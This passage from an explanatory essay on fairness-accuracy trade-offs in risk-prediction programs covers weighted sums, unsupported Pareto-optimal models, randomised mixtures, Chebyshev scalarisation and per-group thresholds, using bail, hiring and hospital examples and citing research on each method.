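At the same weight, the revised utility gives about one eighth as much reward for the improvement and one sixth as much penalty for the deterioration as the original. Kinney could have subtracted 5 from the original utility to lower its level without affecting any choice. COMPAS would then have scored 1.90 for equal opportunity, and for any fixed weights every program's rating would have fallen by the same amount. The level of a utility is arbitrary, so it can't show whether a program is more unfair than inaccurate.

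Comparing programs also reveals problems with these utilities that don't show up when rating COMPAS alone. Suppose a designer puts equal weights on the Brier score and the gap, and none on the logarithmic score. If both utilities are 1/|r|, cutting the gap from 0.145 to 0.10 adds 3.10. The Brier utility is 2.18 and can't fall below 0.5, its value when every forecast is certain and wrong, so it can lose at most 1.68. The designer would therefore accept the worst possible forecasts to cut the gap by 4.5 points. With the revised utility for the gap, the designer would accept a Brier score as low as about −0.55, which is still worse than the score from giving everyone a 50% chance.

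Both gap utilities also grow without limit as the gap approaches zero. Kinney assumes for simplicity that no measure is ever exactly zero, but the forecast of 50% for everyone has a gap of exactly zero. Its utility would be infinite, so it would score higher than COMPAS with any positive weight on fairness.

Kinney says that little can be inferred from the overall value of a single program, and that the function is mainly useful for comparisons. But he also suggests testing whether a program's rating rises as weight moves from fairness to accuracy, and treating a rise as a sign that the program will appeal more to people who care about accuracy. This test doesn't work even as a rough guide, because its result depends on the arbitrary levels of the utilities.

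A designer should instead compare at least two programs under the same weights and see which weights would change the choice. Suppose an alternative to COMPAS had a Brier score of −0.480 and a gap of 0.10. With linear utilities, switching to it would lose 0.021 on the Brier score and reduce the gap by 0.045, so the alternative is better if λ is above about 0.47. If the units change, λ has to change with them, but the choice between the programs stays the same.

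## Finding which models a weighted sum can select

A designer has to know which programs are available, and how much accuracy is lost for a smaller gap with each, to find the weights at which the choice changes. The exact weight hardly matters if narrowing the gap adds little error. Suppose a court could remove a 15-point gap by accepting 0.3 extra points of error. The fairer program would then score better at any λ above 0.02, so people who disagree widely about λ could still agree on the program.

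### How much accuracy fairness costs

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making predictions fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where only some of those who need help can get it. One was a programme in Johnson County, Kansas, that offered mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. The others involved choosing apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and 1,000 school fundraising appeals at risk of failing.

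The researchers measured accuracy by positive predictive value and fairness by recall (the true positive rate), the share of those in need whom the programme selected. They then set a separate score threshold for each group to equalise recall without changing the total number selected, and checked the thresholds on later data. Without separate thresholds, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. Equalising recall changed the positive predictive value by no more than one percentage point in any setting, which is equivalent to five people in Kansas and 100 students in El Salvador.

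A likely reason is that new thresholds mostly replace people just above the cut-off in one group with people just below it in another. Their predicted needs are similar, so the first replacements reduce accuracy only slightly, although later ones reduce it more. The loss may not be small elsewhere. In the bail program, error rose by six points when equalising removed a 15-point gap. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, measured a "price of fairness" on six datasets, including COMPAS, and concluded that the trade-off depends heavily on the domain.

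Some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness may come from using weak models. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from the US census and one from a health survey. In each of 11 tests, they compared 20 methods, most of them designed for fairness, using 50 versions of each. To make the models comparable, they first reset every model's group thresholds to give the highest accuracy. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to meet different limits on the gap in error rates. On every dataset, the resulting frontier matched or beat all the other models, within sampling error.

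For three of the five census datasets, a fairness method produced the most accurate model. Cruz and Hardt infer that those methods helped by producing better risk scores. They also cite a theorem that adjusting thresholds is close to optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities, though counterexamples exist for other kinds of score. They did not test image or text data.

More recent results are mixed. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares methods on seven datasets and reports that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat specialised fairness methods. Methods that add a fairness penalty showed pronounced trade-offs, while a technique that makes the training data more varied improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. But *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy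 Trade-off* reports that adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model gave a consistently worse trade-off than first retraining the model's internal features for this purpose. The results may differ because that experiment concerned gaps in selection rates and used an ordinary model that had not been chosen from a thousand candidates.

A designer should therefore look for better risk scores before deciding how much accuracy to give up. If accuracy and fairness still conflict with the most accurate scores available, the designer needs a weight.

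### Estimating the frontier from limited data

A program's measured error and gap depend partly on which people are in the test data. If the original bail program's figures come from a test on 2,000 people, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points for its 14% error and 3.8 points for its 15-point gap. The real gap could easily be from 11 to 19 points. A designer who tests hundreds of models and keeps those with the best results will also tend to overestimate how good they are, because some will have scored well by chance.

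Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, avoid this by using one part of the data to find an alternative program and the other to test whether it is better. They repeat this with several random splits and take the median result, which makes it harder for an analyst to report only a favourable split. They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in an intensive care programme. They found that the algorithm could be made much fairer without losing accuracy, but couldn't establish that it could be made much more accurate without losing fairness. An organisation in that position can make its program fairer without choosing a weight.

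Other researchers estimate the best trade-off that any program could achieve from the same information. Wilms and Heitz show that this estimate requires only the distribution of the true probabilities within each group, not an accurate prediction for each person. For an artificial population, they found the best trade-offs by testing four million combinations of group thresholds.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, also start from probabilities and group membership alone. They tested their estimate on artificial data, images labelled by many people, and census records of income. Over five runs, the estimated error at each gap was lower than that of every competing method except one, which calculates a different and more optimistic limit. A good estimate of the best possible trade-off should give this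 result. For the census data, however, the probabilities came from a simple statistical model, so the estimate can only be as good as that model.

Their guarantees also require a lot of data. To ensure that the estimated error is within one point of the truth with 95% probability, their formula requires about 860,000 records, plus more to set the thresholds. This bound is cautious, and a much smaller sample would usually be enough.

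Bail data are also incomplete, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend a frontier that Annie Liang and co-authors proposed and use it to work out what such data can still establish. For prediction error and the gap in selection rates, they can sometimes show that an existing program is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They can then construct a single alternative that has less error in both groups and no larger gap, again whatever the missing outcomes. But to estimate a single frontier, they have to assume that detained defendants would have reoffended as often as released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption is doubtful for bail, because judges may have detained people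 for reasons that are not in the records.

Limited data also affect which model the designer gets. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a designer who must use one linear model for two groups and weights each group's error. A model fitted to a sample has a higher weighted error on average than the ideal model. One group's error can also rise while the other's falls, so the result may look as if the designer had chosen different weights. The distance from the ideal frontier shrinks with the square root of the group sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as many records from each group. If the groups differ greatly in how their characteristics predict the outcome, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting similar numbers of records from each, even when the designer's weights favour one group.

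### Models that no weight selects

The frontier may contain models that no weighted sum selects, even if the designer knows the frontier exactly. Suppose a court is choosing among three programs. The last four columns give each program's score, error + λ × gap, at different values of the weight λ. Lower scores are better.

| Program | Error | Gap | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
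| A | 10% | 20 points | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.220 |
| B | 14% | 13 points | 0.153 | 0.179 | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| C | 16% | 2 points | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.168 | 0.172 |

All three models are Pareto-optimal, because each step from A to C increases the error and reduces the gap. The sum selects A when λ is below 1/3 and C when λ is above 1/3. It never selects B, because B beats A only if λ is above 0.57 and beats C only if λ is below 0.18.

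We can see why by plotting error along one axis and the gap along the other. Points with the same weighted sum then lie on a straight line, and λ sets its slope. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching a model. B lies beyond the line joining A and C, as seen from the origin, so the last model the sliding line touches is always A or C. A Pareto-optimal model is called supported if some weight selects it, so A and C are supported and B is unsupported.

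A court could therefore try every possible λ and never find the program with the intermediate error and gap. A tiny change in λ can also have a large effect. Setting λ to "about a third" doesn't determine whether A or C is chosen, because raising it from 0.33 to 0.34 switches the choice from A to C. That switch cuts the gap from 20 points to 2 but causes 600 more wrong predictions in a court with 10,000 defendants.

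### Mixing programs at random

The court can do better than B by choosing randomly between A and C for each defendant, with probability 1/3 for A and 2/3 for C. The expected error is then (10% + 2 × 16%)/3 = 14%, the same as B's. If A and C both disadvantage the same group, the gap is (20 + 2 × 2)/3 = 8 points, compared with 13 for B.

If A and C disadvantage different groups, their gaps partly cancel, and the same mixture has a gap of only about 5 points. Using A for one defendant in eleven would then remove the gap and give an error of about 15.5%. This mixture dominates both B and C.

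Many people would object to deciding a defendant's case by lottery. Wei and Niethammer write that we would be reluctant to accept the arbitrariness of a program that makes all its predictions at random. A mixture of A and C is much less random, because the draw matters only when the two programs disagree. A is wrong for 10% of defendants and C for 16%, so they disagree about at least 6% of defendants and at most 26%.

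That could still be 2,600 people in a court with 10,000 defendants. Two of them with identical records could get different flags, and nothing about either person would explain the difference. A lottery can fairly share something scarce among people with equal claims, but "low risk" labels aren't scarce. A harmless defendant whom C flags and A does not can reasonably ask why chance should decide. A threshold at least treats identical defendants alike, though it is somewhat arbitrary too, since it treats people with risks of 49.9% and 50.1% differently.

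The court may be able to get the benefit of mixing without a lottery. Suppose A and C apply different group thresholds to the same accurate and finely graded risk score. Thresholds between theirs can match the mixture's false positive rate in each group without missing more reoffenders. Wilms and Heitz prove more generally that if a designer can choose any rule, including a different one for each group, the Pareto-optimal rules use fixed thresholds and don't need randomness.

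According to Cruz and Hardt, making both error rates exactly equal across groups may require random decisions in every group but one. In their illustration, allowing a gap of up to 5 points removed the need for randomness. A lottery is therefore most useful when the court can't adjust the thresholds, for instance because it has bought finished programs that output only labels.

### When weights reach the whole frontier

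A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If the achievable pairs of error and gap, together with all worse pairs, form a convex set, every point on the frontier lies on a straight line that touches the set without crossing it. The slope of that line gives a λ at which the point has the lowest possible sum, so a weighted sum can select any point on the frontier.

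Randomising between programs makes the set of achievable error and gap values convex for many measures. A program's error, selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates are all averages over groups whose members don't depend on the program. Mixing two programs therefore mixes these rates in the same proportions, and the mixture's gap is at most the weighted average of the two programs' gaps. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use convexity to estimate a frontier from the best weighted sum at each set of weights. If the set were not convex, this method would miss frontier points that aren't best at any weights.

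Several models can tie for the best weighted sum, in which case the sum doesn't select one of them. If only A, C and mixtures of them are available, and their gaps are in the same direction, the frontier is a straight line. At λ = 1/3 every mixture has the same score, so using A one third of the time scores no better than using it half the time. Liu and colleagues give a condition that rules out such straight stretches. Roughly, at any set of weights there must be few people for whom flagging and not flagging are almost equally good.

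Sharma and colleagues prove that when the designer can choose any classifier and the probabilities vary smoothly, every classifier on the frontier minimises error plus λ times the disparity for some λ. When disparity is the gap in selection rates, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population. If the groups are equally large, this limit is 0.5, because changing one group's selection rate by a point affects half a percent of all defendants, so closing the gap by a point adds at most half a point of error.

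Some training methods also give a convex problem without randomising. Berk and colleagues use linear and logistic regression with a penalty on differences between the groups' predictions. Both the loss and the penalty are convex functions of the model's parameters, so varying λ traces the whole trade-off curve between them. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, state a similar result for weighted sums of the groups' losses. If all the losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, varying the weights reaches every Pareto-optimal model or comes arbitrarily close to it. These results apply to the smooth measures used in training, but after a threshold is applied to the predictions, the achievable pairs of error and gap may not form a convex set.

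Convexity fails in several common situations. A short list of finished programs, such as A, B and C, is not convex unless the court allows mixtures. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks usually doesn't produce a network with the average of their scores.

It can also fail for measures whose denominator depends on the program, even with randomising. Positive predictive value is an example, because its denominator is the number of people the program flags. Here are the results of two imaginary programs and of a mixture that uses each half the time.

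| | Group A: flagged | Group A: PPV | Group B: flagged | Group B: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 100 | 90% | 900 | 90% |
| Second program | 900 | 60% | 100 | 60% |
| Mixture | 500 | 63% | 500 | 87% |

Neither program has a gap, but the mixture has one of 24 points. The second program flags most of the people the mixture flags in group A, and the first flags most of those in group B. A designer who uses this measure can't assume that a lottery will fill in the frontier.

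The problem also arises for systems that choose actions. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for policies that balance three goals: equal treatment of groups, equal outcomes, and a high value for the decision-maker, such as an insurer's revenue. A weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies when the set of policies is not convex, which the paper notes is typical for many ways of representing a policy. It uses a version of Chebyshev scalarisation instead. In tests on Belgian car insurance and an entrepreneurship training programme, this method improved both kinds of fairness with a modest loss of revenue.

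### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation gives each program a score based on its worst shortfall. The designer first finds the best available value of each measure, then multiplies each program's distance from that value by a weight, and keeps only the larger result. With A, B and C, the best error is 10% and the best gap is 2 points. If error has three times the weight of the gap, the score is

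max{3 × (error − 0.10), gap − 0.02}

| Program | 3 × extra error | Extra gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

B has the lowest score, and this holds whenever the weight on error is between about 1.9 and 4.4 times the weight on the gap. On a graph, points with the same Chebyshev score form a corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into the dent where B lies. Wei and Niethammer cite a theorem that for every Pareto-optimal model, some choice of weights makes that model a solution, whether or not the frontier is convex.

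However, not every solution is Pareto-optimal. A program with 14% error and a 14-point gap would also score 0.12, although B dominates it. Bian and colleagues avoid such solutions with a lexicographic version of the method, which breaks ties with a second criterion.

The score also depends on which programs are on the list. Adding a program with 5% error and a 60-point gap lowers the best error to 5%. B's score then rises to 0.27 while A's stays at 0.18, so A becomes the winner. Fixing the reference values in advance prevents this reversal, as it does for normalised scales.

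Wei and Niethammer tested Chebyshev scalarisation on neural networks, using one dataset on reoffending and one on income, which they analysed separately by gender and by race. For each task they trained 1,500 networks, one for each combination of 15 weights and 100 random divisions of the data. They compared these with 1,500 networks from an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to predict each person's group from the first network's predictions, and the first is trained to prevent this. The table shows how many networks from each method were not dominated by any other network from the same method.

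| Task | Chebyshev | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 44 | 13 |
| Income, by race | 33 | 9 |
| Reoffending, by race | 89 | 27 |

These results don't show that the Chebyshev formula is better than a weighted sum. The adversarial method combines two losses with a weight, but it also trains differently and doesn't target the fairness measure that Wei and Niethammer used to count the networks. To isolate the effect of the formula, they would have had to train networks on a weighted sum of the same two measures. Counting undominated networks is also a crude way to compare frontiers, because a single very good network can dominate dozens of mediocre ones.

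In their experiments, many different weights produced nearly the same network, and the method often produced dominated networks, which they attribute mainly to imperfect training. Under the theorem, suitable weights exist for every model on the frontier, but a designer may still struggle to find them.

### Whether the court should want B

If a designer has concluded after reflection that the best program minimises error + λ × gap, they lose nothing by missing B, because A or C has a better score than B for every value of λ.

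No single exchange rate between error and the gap fits a designer who still prefers B to both A and C. Preferring B to A means accepting 4 more points of error to cut the gap by 7, so λ must be at least 0.57. Preferring B to C means rejecting 2 more points of error to cut the gap by another 11, so λ must be at most 0.18. Both preferences are reasonable if each point of a large gap is much worse than each point of a small one.

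A sum with a curved utility can select B. For example, the score error + 8 × gap³ is 0.164 for A, 0.158 for B and 0.160 for C, so it selects B, the lowest. No weight on the squared gap selects B. For any Pareto-optimal program on a finite list, though, some sum of curved utilities selects it. For B, the designer could add a large penalty for any error above 14% and another for any gap above 13 points. Every other program on the list must then incur at least one of the penalties, because otherwise it would match or dominate B. Kinney's theorem therefore doesn't exclude B, although a linear score can't select it.

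Even the designer who cubes the gap should prefer the lottery between A and C, which scores at most 0.144. B is the best choice only for someone who holds such a view, rejects the lottery and has no intermediate thresholds.

Missing B is a fault if the designer is using weights to show other people their options. Suppose analysts try many values of λ and give a judge a list of the programs they find. The list would contain only A and C, and the judge would wrongly conclude that nothing lies between 10% and 16% error. The analysts should also search with the Chebyshev score, or find the most accurate program under each of several limits on the gap, which yields B for any limit from 13 points up to just under 20. Wei and Niethammer propose their method so that people such as regulators can choose from a range of networks.

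A model can also be missing because training failed to find it, even though some weight would select it. The analysts can check for this by scoring every trained model at every weight they used. If a model trained at λ = 0.2 scores better at λ = 0.3 than the model trained at that weight, the run at λ = 0.3 did not find the minimum. The analysts should repeat that run before concluding anything about the shape of the frontier.

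## Reading what a weight does to decisions in each group

A designer who has accurate probabilities and can set a separate threshold for each group can calculate what a given λ means for individual people. Suppose an employer uses a program to predict which applicants would do well in a job, and interviews those with a positive prediction. Group A makes up 80% of the applicants and group B makes up 20%, and the program selects group A more often. The employer wants the rule with the highest value of

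accuracy − λ × selection-rate gap

and sets λ at 0.08.

### The threshold for each group

Imagine 1,000 applicants, one of whom has a probability p of doing well. Selecting this person is right with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p, so selecting them changes the accuracy by (2p − 1)/1,000 on average. It also changes the gap. If the person is one of the 800 in group A, that group's selection rate rises by 1/800 and the gap widens, which costs 0.08/800. Selecting them improves the objective only if

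(2p − 1)/1,000 > 0.08/800

which means p > 0.55. If the person is one of the 200 in group B, selecting them narrows the gap by 1/200, which is worth 0.08/200. The employer should then accept a loss of accuracy of up to that amount, and the threshold falls to 0.30.

In general, the threshold is 1/2 + λ/(2π) for the group with the higher selection rate and 1/2 − λ/(2π) for the other, where π is each group's share of the population. These formulas hold until the gap closes. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) showed that the best rule has this form, with one constant threshold per group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) used the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the exact thresholds for any permitted gap. The lemma gives the test that detects the most real effects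 for a fixed rate of false alarms. Here accuracy takes the place of detections and the gap takes the place of false alarms.

The thresholds make λ easier to judge. When λ is 0.08, the employer interviews an applicant from group B who has a 31% chance of doing well and rejects an applicant from group A who has a 54% chance. An employer who finds that unacceptable has set λ too high.

The same weight moves group B's threshold by 20 points and group A's by 5, because each person is a larger fraction of the smaller group. If group B had the higher selection rate, its threshold would rise to 0.70 and group A's would fall to 0.45. If the groups were equal in size, the threshold would be 0.58 for the group with the higher selection rate and 0.42 for the other. An employer who uses λ = 0.08 in several offices with different mixes of applicants therefore applies different thresholds in each.

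Other gaps lead to other formulas. In this table, q is the share of the whole population who belong to the group and don't have the predicted outcome, and r is the share who belong to the group and do have it. The last column applies the formulas to the bail court from the first section, with two groups of equal size and base rates of 50% and 20%. Its values are calculated with a λ of 0.08, assuming group A has the higher rate on each measure.

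| Gap in the objective | Threshold, higher-rate group | Threshold, other group | Bail court, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1/2 + λ/(2π) | 1/2 − λ/(2π) | 58% and 42% |
| False positive rate | (q + λ)/(2q + λ) | (q − λ)/(2q − λ) | 57% and 44% |
| True positive rate | r/(2r − λ) | r/(2r + λ) | 60% and 36% |

Group B's threshold moves furthest when the fairness measure is the true positive rate. Only 10% of all defendants are reoffenders from group B, so each one has a large effect on that rate. A weight that seems moderate for one measure may be drastic for another.

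### Exact parity at a finite weight

To see how the gap changes with λ, suppose applicants' chances of doing well are spread evenly from 40% to 90% in group A and from 10% to 60% in group B. The formulas then give these results.

| λ | Threshold A | Threshold B | Selected in A | Selected in B | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 33.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.525 | 0.40 | 75% | 40% | 35 points | 33.5% |
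| 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 35.0% |
| 0.096 or more | 0.56 | 0.26 | 68% | 68% | 0 | 35.9% |

The first 25-point cut in the gap adds half a point of error, and the next adds one and a half points. Zeng and colleagues prove that for gaps like these, each further cut of the same size adds at least as much error as the one before. In each of the first three rows, the employer stops where cutting the gap by another point would add λ points of error.

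The gap reaches zero at λ = 0.096, and raising λ further changes nothing, because the gap is an absolute value, which puts a corner in the objective at zero. If the employer moves away from parity by slightly favouring group A, the error falls by 0.096 points for each point of gap, but the penalty rises by λ points, which outweighs the reduction in error whenever λ is above 0.096. Giving group B the higher selection rate increases both the error and the penalty. Parity is therefore the best choice whether λ is 0.1 or 10.

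An analyst who overlooks the corner may keep applying the formulas after the gap has closed. At λ = 0.15, the formulas give thresholds of about 0.59 for group A and 0.125 for group B, which would select 61% of group A and 95% of group B. The correct thresholds are still 0.56 for group A and 0.26 for group B.

The formulas also limit how large λ needs to be to close the gap in selection rates. If λ equals group B's share of 0.2, group B's threshold is zero, so the employer would select everyone in the group and the gap must already have closed. So λ never needs to exceed the smaller group's share. Sharma and colleagues use the larger group's share, which is a looser limit.

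With these applicants, minimizing error + 0.4 × gap² also leaves a gap of 10 points. Multiplying the weight by ten reduces the gap to about 1.2 points, but no finite weight removes it. The squared gap has no corner at zero, so closing a tiny gap barely lowers the penalty. It therefore suits a designer who thinks the last fraction of a point hardly matters, while the absolute gap is better for reaching exact parity.

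### Fixing the weight or fixing the gap

The employer could instead maximise accuracy while keeping the gap at or below a limit, ε. Such problems can be solved with a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best achievable accuracy rises as the limit is loosened. With ε at 10 points, the multiplier in this example is 0.08, and maximising accuracy − 0.08 × gap gives the same thresholds as the limit. If ε is 60 points or more, the limit has no effect and the multiplier is zero. This match between limits and weights depends on the frontier being convex, as it is here.

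A given λ matches a given ε only for one set of data. If the applicants change, an employer who keeps λ fixed gets a different gap, and one who keeps ε fixed is in effect using a different λ.

| Applicants | Gap if λ stays at 0.08 | λ implied by a 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 points | 0.08 |
| Group B grows to 50% | 28 points | 0.125 |
| Group B shrinks to 10% | 0 | 0.045 |
| Chances in group B range from 0 to 50% | 30 points | 0.112 |
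| Chances in group B range from 20% to 70% | 0 | 0.048 |

An employer who keeps the same limit ε on the gap every year isn't maximising the same linear score each time. Someone who thinks of the weight λ as the value of fairness relative to accuracy should fix λ and accept that the gap will vary, while someone who has to meet an outside standard should fix ε.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of neural networks should state a limit whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Developers can't tell from a weight what level they will get, so they may have to train many models to find out. In one example, developers who wanted to remove at least half of a network's parameters needed seven training runs to find a suitable weight. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning even though it relaxes the requirement,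 whereas everyone can see when a stated limit is raised.

Searching for the right λ is less of a burden when the designer only adjusts thresholds because, as Menon and Williamson point out, changing λ then requires no retraining. The gap also never widens as λ rises towards parity, so the designer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range. The point about accountability is stronger, but it applies to limits as well. In the table, an employer with a 10-point limit gives up anywhere from 0.045 to 0.125 points of accuracy to close the last point of the gap, without having chosen that rate. Publishing both the gap and the implied λ would avoid the problem.

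### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a common way to train a model under a fairness limit. The method reduces the problem to a series of ordinary training runs, which can use any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples.

1. Write the limit as a set of inequalities. Each group's selection rate may be at most ε above the overall rate and at most ε below it.
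2. Give each inequality a multiplier, starting with equal values.
3. Turn the multipliers into an extra cost or discount for selecting each person in the training data, and train a classifier to minimise the total cost.
4. Raise the multipliers of the inequalities that the classifier violates and lower those of the inequalities that it meets with room to spare.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, keeping every classifier. Stop when the average of the classifiers and the average of the multipliers are both within a set tolerance of the best response to each other.
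6. For each new person, pick one of the classifiers at random and use its prediction.

The costs in step 3 produce the thresholds derived above. In the hiring example with λ = 0.08, where a wrong prediction has a cost of 1, selecting anyone in group A adds 0.1 to the cost, and selecting anyone in group B subtracts 0.4. A classifier that is given each person's group and minimises these costs has a threshold of 0.55 for group A and 0.30 for group B.

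Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on records of income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It generally matched or beat the earlier methods they compared it with. For designers who don't want random decisions, they also propose the grid of models described earlier, one for each setting of the multipliers. When the grid is used to compare selection rates between two groups, only one number varies. With four groups, three numbers vary, or six for equalised odds, and they consider a grid impractical.

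The method is still in use. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists implementations in both Fairlearn and AIF360. In Fairlearn's version, the user sets a limit and the software finds the multipliers. Fairlearn's *Reductions* guide warns that the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall average, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit, depending on their sizes. For groups of equal size, a limit of 5 points allows a gap of 10. If group A makes up 80% of people and group B 20%, group B's distance from the average is 80% of the gap, so the same limit allows a gap of only 6.25 points.

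Sharma and colleagues compared their estimates with the reductions method and two newer alternatives: OxonFair, which adjusts the thresholds of a finished model, and Fairret, which adds penalties that suit neural network training. For neural networks, Ramirez and colleagues recommend letting the multipliers adapt during a single training run. Each multiplier rises while the model violates the corresponding limit and falls when the model is within it. Libraries such as Cooper and TFCO support this approach.

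### Rules that favour people with lower chances

All the rules so far select the people with the highest probabilities within each group. Pareto-optimal rules always use group thresholds, but Wilms and Heitz show that for some fairness measures the best rule selects the people below the threshold. This can happen with positive predictive value and with measures of how much people gain or lose from a decision, but never with selection rates.

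Wilms and Heitz's example fits a hospital that decides whom to treat. Treatment gives a sick patient a benefit of 1 and a healthy patient a benefit of −1 because of its side effects. The hospital gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness term it treats everyone whose chance of being sick is at least one third. The fairness measure is the gap between two groups' average benefits. In their artificial population, when the gap had to be below about 0.18, the best rule for one group treated only the patients who were *least* likely to be sick.

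One way to close the gap is to reduce the average benefit of the better-off group. If the hospital refuses a patient with a 90% chance of being sick, that group's total expected benefit falls by 0.8 and the hospital loses 0.85, or about 1.06 per unit of benefit removed. If it refuses a patient with a 60% chance, the benefit falls by 0.2 and the hospital loses 0.4, or 2 per unit. Of the patients it could refuse, the hospital therefore loses least per unit by refusing those most likely to need treatment. Treating people who are probably healthy reduces the average benefit at an even smaller loss per unit, so the hospital does that first.

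A weighted sum with a large enough weight on this gap would choose the same rule, which no reasonable hospital would want. The objective rewards a smaller gap however the hospital achieves it. If the hospital added each group's average benefit to the objective with a positive weight, it would never gain by refusing a patient who is very likely to be sick. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives similar advice, recommending that policies be designed around their consequences instead of formal parity conditions. A designer who keeps the gap in the objective should at least check which side of each threshold the rule selects.

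### Designers who may not use group membership

Some designers cannot use group membership when they make decisions, often for legal reasons. Menon and Williamson show that under the best rule in this case, each person's threshold depends on how likely that person is to belong to each group.

In the hiring example, let a be the probability that an applicant belongs to group A, judging from everything else in the application. On average, selecting this applicant widens the gap by a/800 and narrows it by (1 − a)/200. With λ = 0.08 and the gap still open, the threshold works out as

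0.30 + 0.25a

An applicant who is certain to be in group A still faces a threshold of 0.55, and one who is certain to be in group B still faces 0.30. But an applicant from group B whose record looks typical of group A, with a = 0.9, faces 0.525, and so needs a better chance of doing well than if the employer ignored fairness. An applicant from group A with a = 0.4 faces only 0.40. Some of the adjustment therefore benefits the wrong people, and the gap shrinks less for the accuracy the employer gives up.

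A trained model can learn such a rule without anyone intending it. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year and has no access to the sensitive attribute. They calculated the share of each group it selected at each predicted probability. In a version with a selection-rate gap of 5 points, the algorithm had in effect raised the threshold for one group and lowered it for the other, though less sharply than an explicit rule would. This is a single example, but they expect other methods that look for the best trade-off to do the same.

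The reductions method also needs group membership only during training. The finished model can still treat groups differently if other facts about a person, such as their address or school, indicate their group. The objection that people with equal prospects face different standards therefore still applies. Removing group membership from the inputs mainly makes the different standards harder to see. A designer can reveal them by repeating Wilms and Heitz's calculation, if someone is allowed to record group membership for the audit.

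## Setting the weights from people's judgements

A designer can use the group thresholds to see how a given λ affects individual applicants, but still has to choose λ. Designers usually do this by asking people for a numerical rating, a series of choices or a price for each harm. They can instead infer the weights from past decisions.

### Swing weighting

Suppose the candidate programs have accuracies from 0.80 to 0.90 and gaps from 0.02 to 0.20. In swing weighting, the designer imagines a program with the worst value of both, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.20, and decides which one to improve to its best value. If the designer would rather raise the accuracy to 0.90, that improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points. The designer then rates the other swing, reducing the gap to 0.02, on the same scale and gives it, say, 60 points.

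An 18-point cut in the gap is therefore worth 60% as much as 10 points of accuracy, or 6 points, which gives

λ = 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33

The ratio of the ratings, 0.6, is a weight for measures rescaled over these ranges, so using it as λ on the raw measures would make the gap count almost twice as much as the designer intended.

The designer can check the result by comparing whole programs. At λ = 0.33, a program with 86% accuracy and a 20-point gap is as good as one with 80% accuracy and a 2-point gap. If the designer says the first program would need only 84% accuracy to tie, λ would be 0.04/0.18, or 0.22, and at least one of the answers has to change. The designer can also split the swing in half. Cutting the gap from 20 points to 11 and from 11 to 2 should each be worth 3 points of accuracy. A designer who says 4.5 and 1.5 needs a curved utility for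 the gap, even though the two answers add up to the right total.

A modest change in the ratings can change the choice of program. The original bail program scores better than the equalised one when λ is below 0.4. A rating of 60 for the gap gives λ = 0.33, so the original scores better, but a rating of 75 would give λ = 0.42, and the equalised program would score better.

Some people may rate how important fairness is in general instead of how much this swing is worth. An analyst can detect this by changing the ranges. Suppose the designer drops the least accurate candidates, so that accuracy runs only from 0.85 to 0.90. Cutting the gap is still worth 6 points of accuracy, but the whole accuracy swing is now only 5 points, so the gap should get 100 and accuracy about 83. If the designer still gives accuracy 100 and the gap 60, λ falls to 0.17, even though the designer's view of fairness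 has not changed.

### Choosing between pairs of programs

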